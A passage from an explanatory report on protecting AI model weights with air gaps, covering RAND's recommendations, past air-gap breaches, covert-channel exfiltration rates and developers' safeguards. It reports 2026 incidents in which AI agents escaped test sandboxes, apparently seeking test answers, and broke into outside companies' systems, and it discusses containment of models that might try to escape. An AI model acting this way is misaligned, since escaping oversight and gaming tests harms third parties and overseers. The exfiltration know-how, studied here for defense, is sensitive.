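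The armed escort at Los Alamos protected the weights in transit, but after that the developer had to rely largely on the laboratory's security. Confidential computing can reduce this dependence on the customer. The hardware keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, and it can prove which code is running. Shaik (2026), in *Fortanix Confidential AI for Air-Gapped Defense AI*, promotes such a product for isolated defense sites. Fortanix advertises it as protecting both the proprietary model and the data, which suggests that some sellers don't think a customer's air gap is enough to protect their weights.

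With open-weight models, isolation serves only the customer's purpose. Developers who guard closed weights on their own premises have to reconcile isolation with daily research. *So you think you can airgap?* (Edher, 2026), a talk by an Anthropic engineer, discusses protecting weights where a true air gap is impractical because researchers work remotely.

### The isolation failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment meant to isolate them. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, to complete a task. OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks and had turned off some of the safeguards that its public services use. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal server that obtained them from public collections. The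 agents got past these controls, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI thinks they were looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI called this environment "highly isolated". In the table's terms, it was a sandbox with a listed exception. The exception served programmers' routine need for packages, but it meant the agents could contact equipment that had a path to the internet.

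OpenAI first tightened the configuration of its research systems, accepting that this would slow research. It also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes longer-term changes, including more isolated sandboxes, less internet access and tighter control over who can reach model weights. OpenAI also promised stricter requirements for models' behavior throughout development, and more computing power to monitor their written reasoning so that it can intervene sooner. Closer monitoring might have helped, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

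OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet from or through an outside partner's test environment and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the exercises were supposed to take place in isolated, fictional settings. A configuration mistake had left the environment online.

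The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The rate is low, but the runs reached real companies, and Anthropic found them only by reviewing its records. Anthropic then tightened its controls on testing and monitoring. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, also mentions organizational changes and a temporary halt in training, but it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

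Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures don't establish an industry pattern. They do show two ways logical isolation can fail. At OpenAI, the models defeated controls the company had deliberately put in place. At Anthropic, people believed there was isolation when there wasn't. A stronger firewall would help with the first problem only if its own software withstood attack, and it wouldn't help with the second if nobody had switched it on. Regularly trying to connect out from inside the network could catch a mistaken setting, but not an unknown flaw.

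Both environments had a path to the internet, so neither case tests an air gap or shows how often air gaps fail. On a network with no outside connection, the same agents could still have damaged other machines, but taking over those machines would not have given them a route to Hugging Face. Both cases also involved agents reaching outside systems rather than thieves copying weights.

To air-gap such a test, OpenAI would have to remove the server that supplies packages and also move the model's weights, and the machines that run them, inside the isolated network. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers that carry out a model's actions, so the model has to exchange messages with the sandbox throughout the test. If the weights stayed on a connected server, those messages would be an automatic link across the gap.

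## How have air-gapped networks been breached?

Attackers have breached several air-gapped networks, and in most published cases they used a USB drive to get in. Employees have also carried secrets out themselves. Getting malicious software onto an isolated network is usually easier than getting data out, and published accounts tend to be clearer about how the software got in than about how any data got out.

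### Infected drives

In 2008, the US military found a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on its classified networks. William Lynn, the Deputy Defense Secretary, disclosed the incident two years later. *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (Route Fifty, 2010) reports him saying that a foreign intelligence agency had uploaded the worm from a flash drive. CHDS, a US homeland security school, reports his explanation that the worm crossed the gap when someone in the Middle East used a flash drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. Lynn said the department hadn't thought until then that anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

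The worm, agent.btz, was fairly crude. It succeeded because staff used the same drive on both networks and nobody caught the worm in between. Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* reports that the clean-up took nearly 14 months. The Pentagon banned thumb drives for a time, and the CNSS rules on checking drives before use date from 2010.

It is less clear who was responsible and whether any secrets got out. Associated Press (2010) quotes Lynn calling the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever, but he wrote only that data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control". The Brookings title indicates that some insiders doubted a foreign spy agency was behind it. A later US government report blamed Russian groups, according to Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, which reposts a column from The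 Register.

Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, sabotaged Siemens equipment at an Iranian nuclear site. The Center for Internet Security's *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying* says investigators found evidence that someone had physically planted it. That person may not have known, because Stuxnet used a flaw in Windows that let a program on a USB drive start without anyone opening it. Microsoft hadn't yet fixed the flaw, so a virus scan could easily have missed the attack, and a strict ban on outside drives would have been a better defense. Stuxnet could do its damage without sending anything out, whereas a thief who wants model weights must get a very large file back across the gap.

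The Slovak antivirus company ESET (2021) reviewed all the publicly known malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) built to attack air-gapped networks. It counted 17, some built 15 years apart. All of them attacked Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' feature for starting programs automatically from a drive. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in shortcut files over the previous decade, so the late patching common on isolated networks would have helped these attackers.

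In most of the frameworks, an infected computer on the internet puts malware on a drive, and an employee unknowingly carries the malware into the air-gapped network. The less common frameworks seem to need an accomplice on site. About half of all the frameworks can only send information out, so the attackers can't give the malware new instructions once it is inside.

ESET counted tools, and a single tool may have breached many networks or none. Three of the 17 appear only in leaked documents, and ESET never found working copies. ESET also sells software that checks drives, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. But ESET drew on published work from more than ten other organizations, and it found the same route in frameworks from many attackers.

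A later ESET report describes GoldenJackal, a spying group that attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and a government body in a European Union country from 2022 to 2024. At the embassy, malware on an internet-connected computer infected the drives that people plugged into it. Someone then took a drive to an isolated computer and probably opened a disguised file. The drive carried a description of the isolated computer back to the connected one, where the malware sent it to the attackers. On the next trip, the drive carried in the programs they had chosen. If staff moved the drive once a week, the attackers would have waited about a week for each step. Wiping or checking the drive before each crossing could have stopped the attack.

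ESET doesn't know how GoldenJackal first got into the connected computers. It also never found the program that copied files from the isolated computer onto the drive. It infers that such a program existed because another of the group's tools collected files from drives and sent them out over the internet, which makes the theft likely.

More recent attackers have used the same method. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and linked to a group backed by North Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* describes six tools, five of them previously unknown, that use drives to carry commands in and stolen data out. Building these tools shows that the group wanted to cross air gaps, but is weaker evidence that the group has succeeded.

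### Drives of unknown origin

In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a product before the victim receives it. Japan's army may have suffered one, though the evidence is incomplete. Jiji Press' *Malware-Infected USB Brought in by GSDF Member* reports that a regional headquarters began using an infected USB stick in April 2024 and that the army confirmed the malware in February 2025. In September 2026, the army said one of its members had brought the stick in.

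The rules banned members from bringing in their own drives and required a virus check at every use. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (三村, 2026) reports that the headquarters nevertheless registered the stick as official property and used it on systems separated from the internet without checking it for viruses. The defense ministry said that the malware was an old-fashioned type that only copies itself, and that it had found no spread to other systems and no leak.

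The newspaper Nikkei had earlier published a more alarming account based on internal army documents. *隨身碟藏中國病毒 自衛隊系統遭侵入1年未察覺*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, summarizes that account. Six of eight drives carried the malware, and staff had plugged them into more than 50 of the headquarters' roughly 480 computers. Nearly half of the computers they were plugged into were on a closed network that handled command orders. The army's antivirus software did not scan USB drives, so nobody noticed the malware for almost a year, until a member looked into why a computer had become slow.

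The drives were counterfeits with a cheap memory card inside. They showed a capacity of 1 TB but held about a quarter of that. The army's cyber unit suspected that someone had added the malware during assembly, which would make this a supply-chain attack, but the army still doesn't know where its member got the drive. Its internal documents named Ishikawa Prefecture as the source of the drives, but the prefecture found no record of supplying them, according to Financial News (2026). Nikkei linked the malware to a Chinese hacking group, which the ministry hasn't confirmed. The case is good evidence that checks failed at a headquarters with written rules, but it doesn't show that anyone was targeting the Japanese army.

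In a Register column reposted by Drudge Retort, a man named Henkel, who says he was a junior 22-year-old at the time, recalls US Air Force personnel buying flash drives from shops in places like Kabul and using them on both classified and unclassified systems. He says that enemies of the United States noticed and began selling infected drives to the shopkeepers. One man's recollection is weak evidence, but buying only from trusted suppliers, as CNSS now requires, would have kept those drives out.

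### Insiders

Someone with access to an isolated network can copy its files without breaking in. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network, and gave them to WikiLeaks, which published them. A court-martial convicted her in 2013. emptywheel (2011), a national security blog, quotes a Washington Post article pointing out that the defenses built after agent.btz hadn't prevented this transfer. Those defenses were mainly meant to keep a worm out, and Manning had permission to read the files.

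She wrote them to rewritable CDs. Disabling the disc writer on her computer, or requiring a second person for each transfer, would have made this much harder. US practice now includes both measures.

Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency, took a large collection of classified documents in 2013 and gave them to journalists. Administrators are particularly dangerous insiders because they often control permissions and logs. The agency's director later told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. The rule that a data transfer agent should not also be an administrator addresses the same weakness.

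Documents are small, which helped both leakers. If a diplomatic cable takes up 7 KB, 250,000 of them fit on three CDs. A 1 TB file of model weights would need more than 1,400 CDs but would fit on one portable drive.

### Covert channels and the size of model weights

A covert channel carries data through something not meant for communication, such as radio noise from a cable, the sound of a fan or a blinking light. Malware must already be running on the isolated computer to produce the signal, and a receiver has to be close enough to pick it up. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a recent demonstration that used changes in USB power, including the power that charges a phone.

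Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have built many covert channels that carry data across air gaps. BitWhisper sent about 8 bits per hour using heat passing between neighboring computers, while LED-it-GO reached about 4,000 bits per second using a hard drive's activity light. ESET found no covert channel of this kind in any of the 17 malware frameworks it studied. It mentions alleged real-world attacks, but says nobody had published a peer-reviewed analysis of one. It advises securing USB drives first.

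The table shows how long it would take to send a 256-bit encryption key and a 1 TB file of weights by different routes.

| Route | 256-bit key | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, at 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 114 million years |
| A covert channel at 1 kbit/s | About a quarter of a second | 254 years |
| A hard drive's light, at 4 kbit/s | 0.06 seconds | 63 years |
| Copying to a portable drive at 1 Gbit/s | Under a millionth of a second | 2.2 hours, plus the walk out |

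A covert channel is therefore a serious threat to a key but hardly any threat to a whole model. To send 1 TB within a year, an attacker would need about 250 kbit/s, over 60 times the rate of LED-it-GO. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes would cut the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, but sending it at 1 kbit/s would still take 63 years. A thousand infected machines, each sending a different part at that rate, could send the full file in about three months if their signals didn't interfere and the attacker could keep enough receivers nearby.

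There is an important exception if the thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a stolen backup. The thief then needs only the key, which even a slow channel could transmit in a quarter of a second.

These calculations don't apply to an insider who carries the data out on a disk. Someone who takes ten minutes to carry a 1 TB drive from the server room to the car park moves data at an average of 13 Gbit/s, about 13 million times as fast as the 1 kbit/s channel. Shielding the room and limiting the network's outgoing bandwidth wouldn't slow that person. Copying the data to the drive takes a couple of hours at 1 Gbit/s, so monitoring might catch it, but the more reliable defenses are to disable the ports, prevent anyone from working alone with the weights, and search people as they leave.

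Stealing large files is harder with malware that relies on an unwitting courier. If an employee regularly carries a 64 GB drive across the gap and the malware can fill it each time, moving 1 TB takes 16 trips, and somebody would probably notice that the drive was always full. Spies who want only a few documents don't need to fill the drive or wait for so many trips.

### What the record leaves out

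ESET says in its GoldenJackal report that breaching an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one, and that only advanced groups have built frameworks for it. The need for a courier also slows attackers. But the Japanese case suggests that ordinary malware can get inside with no special effort, so an air gap probably does more to hinder theft than to prevent infection. Alexis Dorais-Joncas of ESET calls air gaps "not a silver bullet", because attackers can still exploit outdated systems and careless employees.

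The published cases are also a biased sample. Antivirus companies get much of their information from automatic reports from customers' machines, which isolated machines don't send. ESET found that several frameworks had been active for years before anyone exposed them. RAND's experts said much the same about state attacks in general.

*Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which the security company Sygnia traced a group it links to China into part of a large organization's network that had no direct internet connection. The intruders had come in through connected servers, so that part of the network was logically isolated rather than air-gapped. They had gone undetected for nearly a decade, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The isolation hampered the clean-up because most of the affected machines couldn't download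 clean software, and Sygnia had to build a laboratory to test its repairs first.

Undetected breaches make air gaps look safer than they are. Failed attacks also often go unreported, which makes air gaps look less safe, because an attacker who gives up at the gap rarely leaves anything to publish, and a guard who confiscates an infected drive may never learn what was on it. There is no public count of undetected breaches or failed attacks, so ESET's 17 frameworks can't be used to estimate how likely an air gap is to hold.

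## Why do some experts want model weights kept on air-gapped networks?

The proposal to isolate model weights comes mainly from RAND (2024). RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and that the missing defenses might take about five years to develop and install. It therefore urged AI companies to start early on several long projects, including completely isolated networks for training and research. The right level of protection depends on what the model can do and whether something similar is already public, and RAND didn't claim that every model needs this much.

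### RAND's recommendation

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. Attackers can run their own code on a company's machines, use stolen passwords, break the system that checks passwords, or get around it, for example through a forgotten backup. They can also exploit weaknesses specific to AI systems, tap into networks, break into buildings, tamper with supplies, or bribe and blackmail staff.

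An air gap helps most against attacks that arrive over a network. It does little against a bribed engineer, and one of the 38 attacks RAND lists is breaking into an air-gapped network. RAND warns that strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a weakness in another, so its SL5 recommendation combines the isolated network with many other measures.

RAND expects training to take place on the isolated network, along with any research that needs direct access to the weights. Transfers out of the network should be rare, and several people must review and approve each one, even a printed page. Data may leave only on encrypted, easily destroyed devices that can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. For a 2 TB model the limit would be 20 GB, so a DVD would be acceptable but many USB drives would not. The total leaving by all routes may not exceed 50 GB a month.

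That allowance is generous for written results, since 50 GB holds roughly 8 billion words, but it is small compared with the weights. A thief who captured all of it every month would need 40 months to remove a 2 TB model, or 10 months if they first compressed it to a quarter of its size. SL5 also keeps SL4's rule that hardware must limit the combined output of all network connections to a small share of the weights per year. RAND suggests 5%, a rate at which removing the 2 TB model would take 20 years, but says the figure needs more research.

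Armed guards also protect the site at all times, and nobody works with the system alone. Staff inspect every device frequently, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden transmitters. They physically remove or disable cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi parts and USB ports rather than switching them off in software. If an important service fails, they are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault. RAND explains that spies could cause such a failure on purpose, hoping the company would bypass its own defenses to fix it.

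RAND does allow outside connections to the "completely isolated network" when they are critical to running a service. If data crossed such a connection automatically, the network would no longer be air-gapped.

For the copies that answer customers, RAND prefers a different solution, a tamperproof device modeled on the hardware security module (HSM), which stores a secret key and uses it without letting anyone read it. The new device would take in requests and send out answers while keeping the weights inside. RAND suggests that this would be far more robust than the other approaches it describes, including the isolated network. But RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes one, under the name "secure weight module", as a proposal. Air gaps are a more practical starting point because they already exist.

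Even so, an air gap alone would not have achieved SL5. RAND judged the full set of measures impossible in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

### Where RAND's experts disagreed

RAND's recommendations are a compromise between experts who disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures, which don't include an isolated network, would protect weights from every attacker. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. An air gap would be unnecessary if the first group were right, and would do little against those states if the second group were right. The case for an air gap therefore depends on a middle position, that leading states can defeat ordinary defenses but an air gap would often stop them.

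The experts also disagreed about the measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some called limits on outgoing data an incredibly useful defense that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive.

Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, argues for a short list in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He doubts that any head of an AI company has 50 employees who they are 98% sure would never steal the weights. Even with 50 such employees, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With ten, it falls to 18%.

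This calculation treats a 2% doubt about someone as a 2% chance that they will steal, and it assumes the employees act independently. It also supports restricting access rather than using an air gap, because all 50 people would work inside the gap. RAND thinks companies can ease the conflict by giving most staff an interface that lets them use the model but not copy the file.

### The argument in four premises

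The argument for air-gapping weights has four main premises:

1. Nobody can undo a theft of weights.
2. One file holds most of the value of an entire training run.
3. Some states have the motive and the means to steal it.
4. Companies can't make a connected system safe enough against those states.

If all four are true, and the model could do serious harm in the wrong hands, its developer has good reason to keep the weights off any connected network. This conclusion also depends on an air gap stopping those states much more often than defenses on a connected network would.

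The first premise is clearly true of the file itself, but the file's value can fall as newer models overtake it. Nevo says how much this matters depends on the thief's purpose. A country that wants an economic advantage would gain less from an old model, although he thinks a theft could still put it years ahead of where it would otherwise be. For someone who wants to cause harm with a dangerous model, it makes no difference that the developer has a better one a few months later.

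Even one stolen copy of a model could also make international AI agreements harder to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how governments could check each other's compliance. To verify limits on how people use a model, inspectors would have to monitor every running copy. They might manage this if all the copies were in a few data centers, but they would miss a stolen copy running elsewhere.

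The second premise is mostly right, and Nevo considers the other things a thief would need minor compared with producing the weights. Having so much of the value in one file also helps the defender. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with the techniques behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A company can keep the weights in a few guarded places, and few of its employees need to read the full file. An air gap therefore suits weights better than techniques, though a rival who learned the techniques might be able to train a similar model.

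### Would states steal weights, and could they?

There is good evidence that states have the means. Nevo's main example is the attack on the software company SolarWinds, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers tampered with the company's updates, and 18,000 organizations installed them. The attackers then chose more than 200 of these organizations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, for further intrusion and directed each intrusion by hand, which shows how much effort a state will put into many targets at once. No one caught them for about 14 months.

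China also has an unusual source of zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. According to Nevo, Chinese rules require researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hacking units.

The evidence of a motive to steal weights is less direct. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026, three US agencies accused six China-based firms of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale by collecting their answers. If the accusation is right, these firms badly want those abilities. But they are companies rather than spy agencies, and a firm that can learn enough from a model's answers has less reason to steal its weights.

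There is little public evidence that states have stolen weights from a leading AI company. The two losses that RAND counted became public because people shared the files online, and neither is known to have involved a foreign government. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the draft SL5 standard's lead author, mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. That case shows that insiders take valuable secrets from AI companies, but the documents weren't weights.

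A successful theft by a spy agency might never become public. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on an interview with Nevo and his co-author Dan Lahav, points out that a skilled thief can copy weights without changing the original file, so the owner may not notice. A spy would also have little reason to publish them. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that states haven't tried or succeeded. Without known cases, nobody outside government can say how often states try, and estimates of the risk are based on what states have stolen from other targets.

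### Can a company protect weights on a connected network?

RAND claimed only that a company using off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice couldn't defend a connected system against a determined and capable state. New equipment could change that, and RAND has proposed a device for storing weights that is meant to do so.

AI companies start with weak security because much of the software for training and running models is insecure. Nevo says that developers wrote it in a hurry, that it depends on a vast amount of other people's code, and that some of its documentation warns against using it in a secure environment. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She based this on informal contact with the companies, and she thought some were much further behind.

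This shows that the companies' defenses were poor, but not that the best possible connected defenses would fail. A company at SL2 could improve its security greatly without an air gap by meeting SL3 and then SL4. The premise needs evidence that a state could still breach a company at SL4, and for that RAND relies mainly on the judgment of its experts, who were divided.

AI systems' hacking abilities have since strengthened the premise. Thiergart describes how someone used o3 in May 2025 to find a zero-day in Linux, the operating system on most servers. She says experts had considered this a high bar for a model. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's models found and exploited a zero-day in the one service they were allowed to reach, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. If models can find such flaws cheaply, attackers less capable than a leading state may be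 able to get through defenses that would have stopped them in 2024.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published an essay on SL5 by people who worked on RAND's study. They expect attackers to benefit sooner, because a defender has to test a new tool, get it approved and install it across many systems. This is a reasonable prediction about the short run, but it is harder to say who will have the advantage once defenders are using the tools too.

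It is unclear whether an air gap would do much better. It would have removed the models' route to the internet in July, but isolated networks also develop unintended connections. Many classified US networks run programs that repeatedly try to reach the internet, to confirm that it is unreachable. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. The figure is one person's recollection, and most of the incidents may have been brief and harmless, but it suggests that a company should test its air gap continually, which RAND requires from SL4 upward.

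### How weights compare with other isolated secrets

Air gaps already protect several other kinds of secrets, and supporters of air gaps often argue by analogy with those secrets. The table compares them, using rough estimates of typical cases.

| | Closed model weights | Classified documents | Root signing keys | Weapon designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Terabytes | Kilobytes to megabytes each | A few kilobytes at most | Varies widely, but one person can remember key facts |
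| People who need access | Few need to read the file, but thousands or millions may use the model | From a handful to hundreds of thousands | A few | Vetted specialists |
| Need for a live outside connection | Constant for a public service, little or none for some research | Usually none | None | None |
| Speed of ageing | Months to a few years, though dangerous abilities may matter for longer | Days to decades | Years, until the key expires or the owner replaces it | Decades |
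| Harm if copied | The thief can use the model without limits or supervision | Exposes plans, methods and informants | Forged websites until browsers stop trusting the key | Helps the thief build the weapon |

Weights are most like documents and weapon designs in that their owner can't recall a stolen copy. In some ways, weights are easier to protect than documents. People have to read a document to use it and can then repeat what it says, but they can use a model without reading its weights, and nobody could remember a useful part of them. Weights are also large enough to make a limit on outgoing data worthwhile, whereas a 50 GB monthly allowance would hardly slow a thief who wanted a few documents.

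RAND modeled its tamperproof device on the way root keys are protected, because owners need to use those keys without letting anyone see them. Unlike weights, root keys are replaceable. In 2011, according to RAND, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, produced false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates. An AI company has no similar way to stop a thief's computers from running its stolen weights.

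The analogy with root keys and weapon designs is weakest for commercial models, which are used far more. A root key stays locked away most of the time, and weapon designers can work inside a closed laboratory. A popular model has to run day and night on many machines to answer millions of questions from the public.

Stolen weights could also cause harm much sooner than a stolen nuclear weapon design, though how serious the harm would be depends on the model. A country with the weapon design still needs uranium or plutonium and the facilities to build the weapon, while a thief with the weights needs only suitable chips, which many companies and governments already have.

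Experience at nuclear weapons laboratories also suggests that thieves would target the least protected copy of the weights. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington research center CSIS, warns that as the laboratories become harder to break into, spies have more reason to attack the companies and universities that share data with them. An air-gapped training site would be of limited value if ordinary data centers held the same weights, so RAND's SL5 measures apply to every copy.

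### The internal-research argument

RAND assumed in 2024 that most uses of a frontier model would require it to be available online. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to change for the most capable models. They argue that once a company's AI systems are close to doing all of its AI research, a model would create more value by running experiments inside the company than by answering customers. They cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own.

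Isolating a model that only its developer uses would sacrifice less income, because the model doesn't need a connection to customers. In a hypothetical example, a company would lose $40 billion if someone stole its weights, and an air gap would cut the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5%. The air gap would save an average of $6 billion a year (15% of $40 billion). That wouldn't be worthwhile if the company had to give up $20 billion a year in profit from customers. If it already used the model mainly for research and would give up only $2 billion, it would come out $4 billion ahead, before the cost of building the network and any delay to the research. An air gap can therefore become worthwhile when a company would give up less profit from customers, even if thieves become no more capable.

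The potential loss would probably grow as well. A rival that stole such a model could use it as an automated research staff to build better models. Thiergart adds that a rival might prefer sabotage. If AI research were speeding up rapidly, she argues, an attack that delayed the leading company by weeks or even days might put it permanently behind. In her view, security would therefore still matter if China had caught up and had no need to steal American weights. An air gap would make remote sabotage harder, although tampered data could still enter through approved transfers.

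Thiergart also wants strong containment in case the models try to escape or take over a data center. She doesn't think any design could contain an AI far more capable than people indefinitely, but she thinks containment could allow time to find something better. An isolated network could therefore both protect the weights from outsiders and restrict what the model can reach.

The argument relies on a forecast that may be wrong. Sales to customers may remain the main source of income, or companies may need that income to pay for the computers that run their automated research. A company could try to get both security and income by isolating its newest model and selling an older one, but it would keep most of the income only if customers didn't move to a competitor that sold its own newest model.

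Competition could also stop a company from isolating its models even when isolation would benefit society. The IFP essay argues that an AI company would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and may fall behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on security. It therefore asks the US government to develop the technology and help build highly secure data centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government and the companies would not have to use all of it immediately, but it would be ready if a model became important enough to national security. The essay would reserve air-gapped access for the most flexible kinds of work with the most sensitive material.

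## What isolation do AI developers use for their weights today?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several accounts of how it protects its weights, the latest in October 2026. They describe connected networks that restrict outgoing traffic, and air-gapped work that has only reached the prototype stage. Anthropic doesn't claim to run any commercial model behind a full air gap.

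Other developers, such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, may do more or less than Anthropic to isolate their weights. OpenAI promised tighter control over access to its weights after its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. Most of the evidence about Anthropic comes from the company itself. Anthropic (2026) says it removed some details from the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, partly to avoid helping attackers. It shares the full version with all full-time employees, so that version probably also leaves out the most sensitive details of the company's defenses.

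### The 2025 safeguards

Anthropic announced a large set of controls on its weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, it applied rules called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which cover both misuse by customers and theft of the weights. Anthropic's ASL numbers don't correspond to RAND's security levels.

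The control closest to isolation is a limit on outbound bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. RAND's limits on outgoing data use the same idea. Anthropic called its May 2025 limits "preliminary" and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights unnoticed. Those limits were evidently not yet that low.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says it may eventually be necessary to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and calls the company's limits on outbound bandwidth a step in that direction. The limits don't disconnect the network, but they help prepare for an air gap because engineers can't set a low limit until they know what data leaves the network and why. They would need the same information before cutting the network off. Anthropic says the limits forced it to find this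 out.

Access to the weights also requires a second person's approval. The employee requesting it must log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers. An October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page also included planting fake weights to catch intruders. The company counted more than 100 new controls. Security and related jobs made up 5.2% of its staff, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need.

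### Who the safeguards are meant to stop

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and broad state hacking campaigns that don't single out the company. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with similar resources. RAND recommends an isolated network to defend against roughly these excluded attackers, so it isn't surprising that Anthropic didn't build one in 2025.

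ASL-3 also excludes "sophisticated insiders", a term Anthropic defines to include anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore doesn't cover theft by the employees best placed to commit it, even those who know little about hacking. Anthropic widened this exclusion on May 14, 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect. Before that, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

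Anthropic leaves out the strongest attackers because, it says, further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible for a state that already has weapons scientists, but less so for an employee, who could sell the weights to someone without that expertise. The two-person rule makes theft by an employee harder, though the standard doesn't guarantee protection against it. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is supposed to withstand insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

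Anthropic's weights also run on other companies' equipment. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including access logs, protection against insiders and "logical separation", but it doesn't require an air gap.

### The 2026 changes

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses because the company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its protection. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many AI agents that older access controls no longer worked well.

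Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 31, 2026, gives the most important result for isolation, which is that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. A thief facing only a bandwidth limit can still send data slowly to any address, but a default block means the thief must first find or create an approved route. Anthropic doesn't list the exceptions, though any cluster that answers customers must have at least one to send the answers out.

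Anthropic also reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The October 2024 plan was to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights altogether. The word "reducing" suggests that some standing access remained in 2026, though possibly only to customer data.

This took a lot of work even without an air gap. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs within a few months, by early summer.

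After test models reached the internet from a partner's environment, Anthropic also reviewed recent tests inside its own sandboxes. It found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources without permission. It did find several incorrect settings that models had used, though none of these incidents compromised systems outside the sandbox. The review covered tests of models rather than the storage of weights, but its findings are a reason for caution about any isolation that depends on settings. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that a sandbox is sealed before each evaluation. By default, it allows only one outside connection, to the model itself, which means the weights stay on a machine outside the sandbox.

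### What Anthropic has committed to

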